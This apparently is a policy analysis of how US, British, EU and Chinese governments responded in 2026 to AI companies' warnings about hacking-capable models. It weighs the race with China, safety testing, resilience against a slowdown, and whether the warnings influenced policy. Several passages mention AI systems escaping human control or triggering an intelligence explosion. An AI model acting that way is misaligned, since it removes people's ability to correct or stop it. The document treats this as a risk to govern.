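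In January, Tuquero (2026) found in *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI* that experts put the real U.S. lead over China at a few months. Amodei hoped a delay would gain a year or two. If the United States alone slowed down for that long, it would probably lose its lead and fall behind, unless Chinese developers depend so heavily on copying American models that they would slow down too.

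The same arithmetic gives little support to objections to safety tests. A 30-day review delays each model by at most 30 days, and by less if the company trains the next one in the meantime. Trump's claim that America leads "by a lot" also weakens his case, because a country with a large lead can accept some delay.

The arithmetic doesn't count against a slowdown that both countries observe, either. In their July statement, staff asked for tools to make one possible, and Altman wrote in September that companies needed the government's help with international coordination. He added that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". A developer gains little from being first if it can't control its model.

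Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) argues that limits on releasing American models could also help Chinese companies more directly, by driving foreign customers to them. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the August framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download. A Chinese developer can therefore publish a model that is good at hacking while an American developer waits for approval. This gap could be as much a reason to extend the rules to open models sold in the United States as to relax them.

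### Britain, the European Union and China

Britain responded mostly by preparing. Its AI Security Institute tested Mythos, advised organisations to improve their basic security, and helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch. After Coxon's resignation, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence and a Labour member of parliament proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models, but neither was announcing government policy.

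The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents, but it was passed in 2024, so it can't be a response to the warnings of 2026. The European Commission's agreement with Anthropic for access to Mythos, confirmed on 1 June, is more likely to be one. When EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI in November, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen emphasised plans for seven large computing centres costing about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness* (2026). Europe wanted to depend less on other countries for AI, as well as to make it safer.

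Conner points out that outsiders do not know whether the unpublished American framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, British and European testers may lose the early access they rely on to advise hospitals and banks on how to prepare.

One Chinese response came on 13 September, when the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that foreign powers could use AI to threaten social order and singled out Mythos and an OpenAI model for their hacking abilities. A security minister will treat an American company's statement that its model can break into almost anything as news about a rival's weapons. He can respond by strengthening defences or demanding a Chinese equivalent, so a warning meant to encourage caution may speed up the race to build such models.

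Other Chinese statements were closer to the companies' concerns. Euronews' *Enter the hoax buster* (2026) contrasted Trump's posts with calls for guardrails from Europe and China. On 3 November China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering an AI system's whole life, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). The same month, an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), warned that advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

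The essay does not bind Chinese companies, and a government may publish one to look responsible or to encourage its rival to slow down. But it still counts against the claim that China would never discuss limits, as do the November talks in Shenzhen between Trump and President Xi Jinping. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*.

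### Resilience or a slowdown

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued for preparation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI to transform society and its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think people and organisations, which change more slowly than models, will set the pace of its effects. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume this would lead to superintelligence.

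They propose reforming institutions and making society better able to withstand and recover from harm. They call this resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. A practical advantage is that a country can begin the work alone. A hospital with well-maintained software is safer whether an attacker uses an American model, a Chinese one or none, so the China argument is not a reason to leave that software unrepaired.

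People who want a halt or a slowdown reply that resilience works only against harms a society survives. Governments usually learn from disasters. Congress passed its main banking reform, the Dodd-Frank Act, in July 2010, about nine months after unemployment in the financial crisis had peaked at 10 per cent. The economy could recover while lawmakers argued. If an AI system more capable than people escaped control, governments might have no later chance to legislate, so on this view they must act beforehand. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's AI testing centre, warned in September of a "catastrophic and irreversible" loss of control in the very near term.

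The two sides mostly disagree about whether dangerous abilities will arrive gradually enough for institutions to adapt. By November, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the open-source flaws reported to them through Project Glasswing. Kapoor and his colleagues could cite this as proof that institutions are the bottleneck and need investment, while their opponents could cite it as proof that institutions can't keep up, so the models must be delayed.

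For cyberattacks, the case for resilience is stronger than the case for a slowdown. Attacks are frequent and mostly survivable, defenders can learn from each one, and comparable models have already spread too widely to be recalled. For a loss of control, resilience works only if the worst outcome comes slowly or not at all, while the case for a slowdown assumes it will come quickly. Society would also need to use the time a slowdown gained, which both Altman and Anthropic had described as a chance to prepare.

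### Influence and coincidence

A government that acts after a warning may have acted for other reasons. The evidence that the warning influenced it is stronger if officials cited the warning, adopted a measure that resembles its recommendations, or abandoned an earlier position. The evidence is weaker if an election, an incident or a lobbying campaign could also explain the decision.

| Response | Timing | What officials said they were responding to | Judgement |
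|---|---|---|---|
| US officials warn banks, April | Hours after the Mythos announcement | Mythos | Influence, though private briefings may have mattered more than the public text |
| Executive order, June | Eight weeks after Mythos | "New national security considerations" | Probable influence of the model's abilities |
| Export controls, June | Soon after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 launched | Risk of spreading the models | Probable influence of Amazon's report |
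| "Looking at controls", July | Eight days after OpenAI's disclosure | A question about the break-in | Influence on words only |
| Calls for rules in Congress, September | One day after Coxon's posts | Warnings by AI insiders | Influence on words, little on proposals |
| "Hoax" posts, September | Two days after Amodei's essay | Calls for restraint | Influence, in the opposite direction |
| Task force, October | Three weeks after the "hoax" posts | Keeping America's lead | Sequence only |
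| Trump accepts guardrails, November | Two months after Coxon and Amodei | Risks in general | Sequence only |

The midterm elections on 3 November make political reactions after August harder to interpret. Data centres had become a major campaign issue, so some candidates had reason to sound tough on AI companies whether or not Coxon resigned. The elections may explain why so many members of Congress thought it worth speaking at all, though they don't easily explain why they did so on the same day in September. Lichtenberg makes a similar point about Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google in 2023, when there was no public backlash for politicians to join.

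Trump's case is harder to interpret. If he softened his tone in October to protect Republican candidates, one would expect him to harden it after the vote, and on 19 November he did oppose robust regulation. But he was speaking to foreign leaders, whose rules could affect American companies, and he still conceded that AI had bad elements. His meeting with the executives or his talks with Xi could also explain the change.

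The clearest sign of lobbying's influence is in the June order, where the access period fell from 90 days to 30. But the link to Sacks comes from outsiders, and Trump himself spoke only of America's lead. Personal access to Trump did not guarantee influence either, as Altman met him in the week before Trump published the "hoax" posts.

AFP described Congress as deadlocked in mid-September, so the resignation that drew the most political comment had not yet led to a law. The two firmest American measures came in June, before the break-ins became public and before Coxon resigned. Both concerned hacking, which, unlike extinction, was a danger that officials could test for themselves and that existing agencies were already responsible for preventing.

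Earlier drafts of the June order could show how much Anthropic's announcement mattered. If a draft from before 7 April already included the clearinghouse and the trusted partners, the administration was following its own plan. If both first appeared in the weeks after the announcement, Anthropic probably influenced the order's measures as well as the sense of danger.
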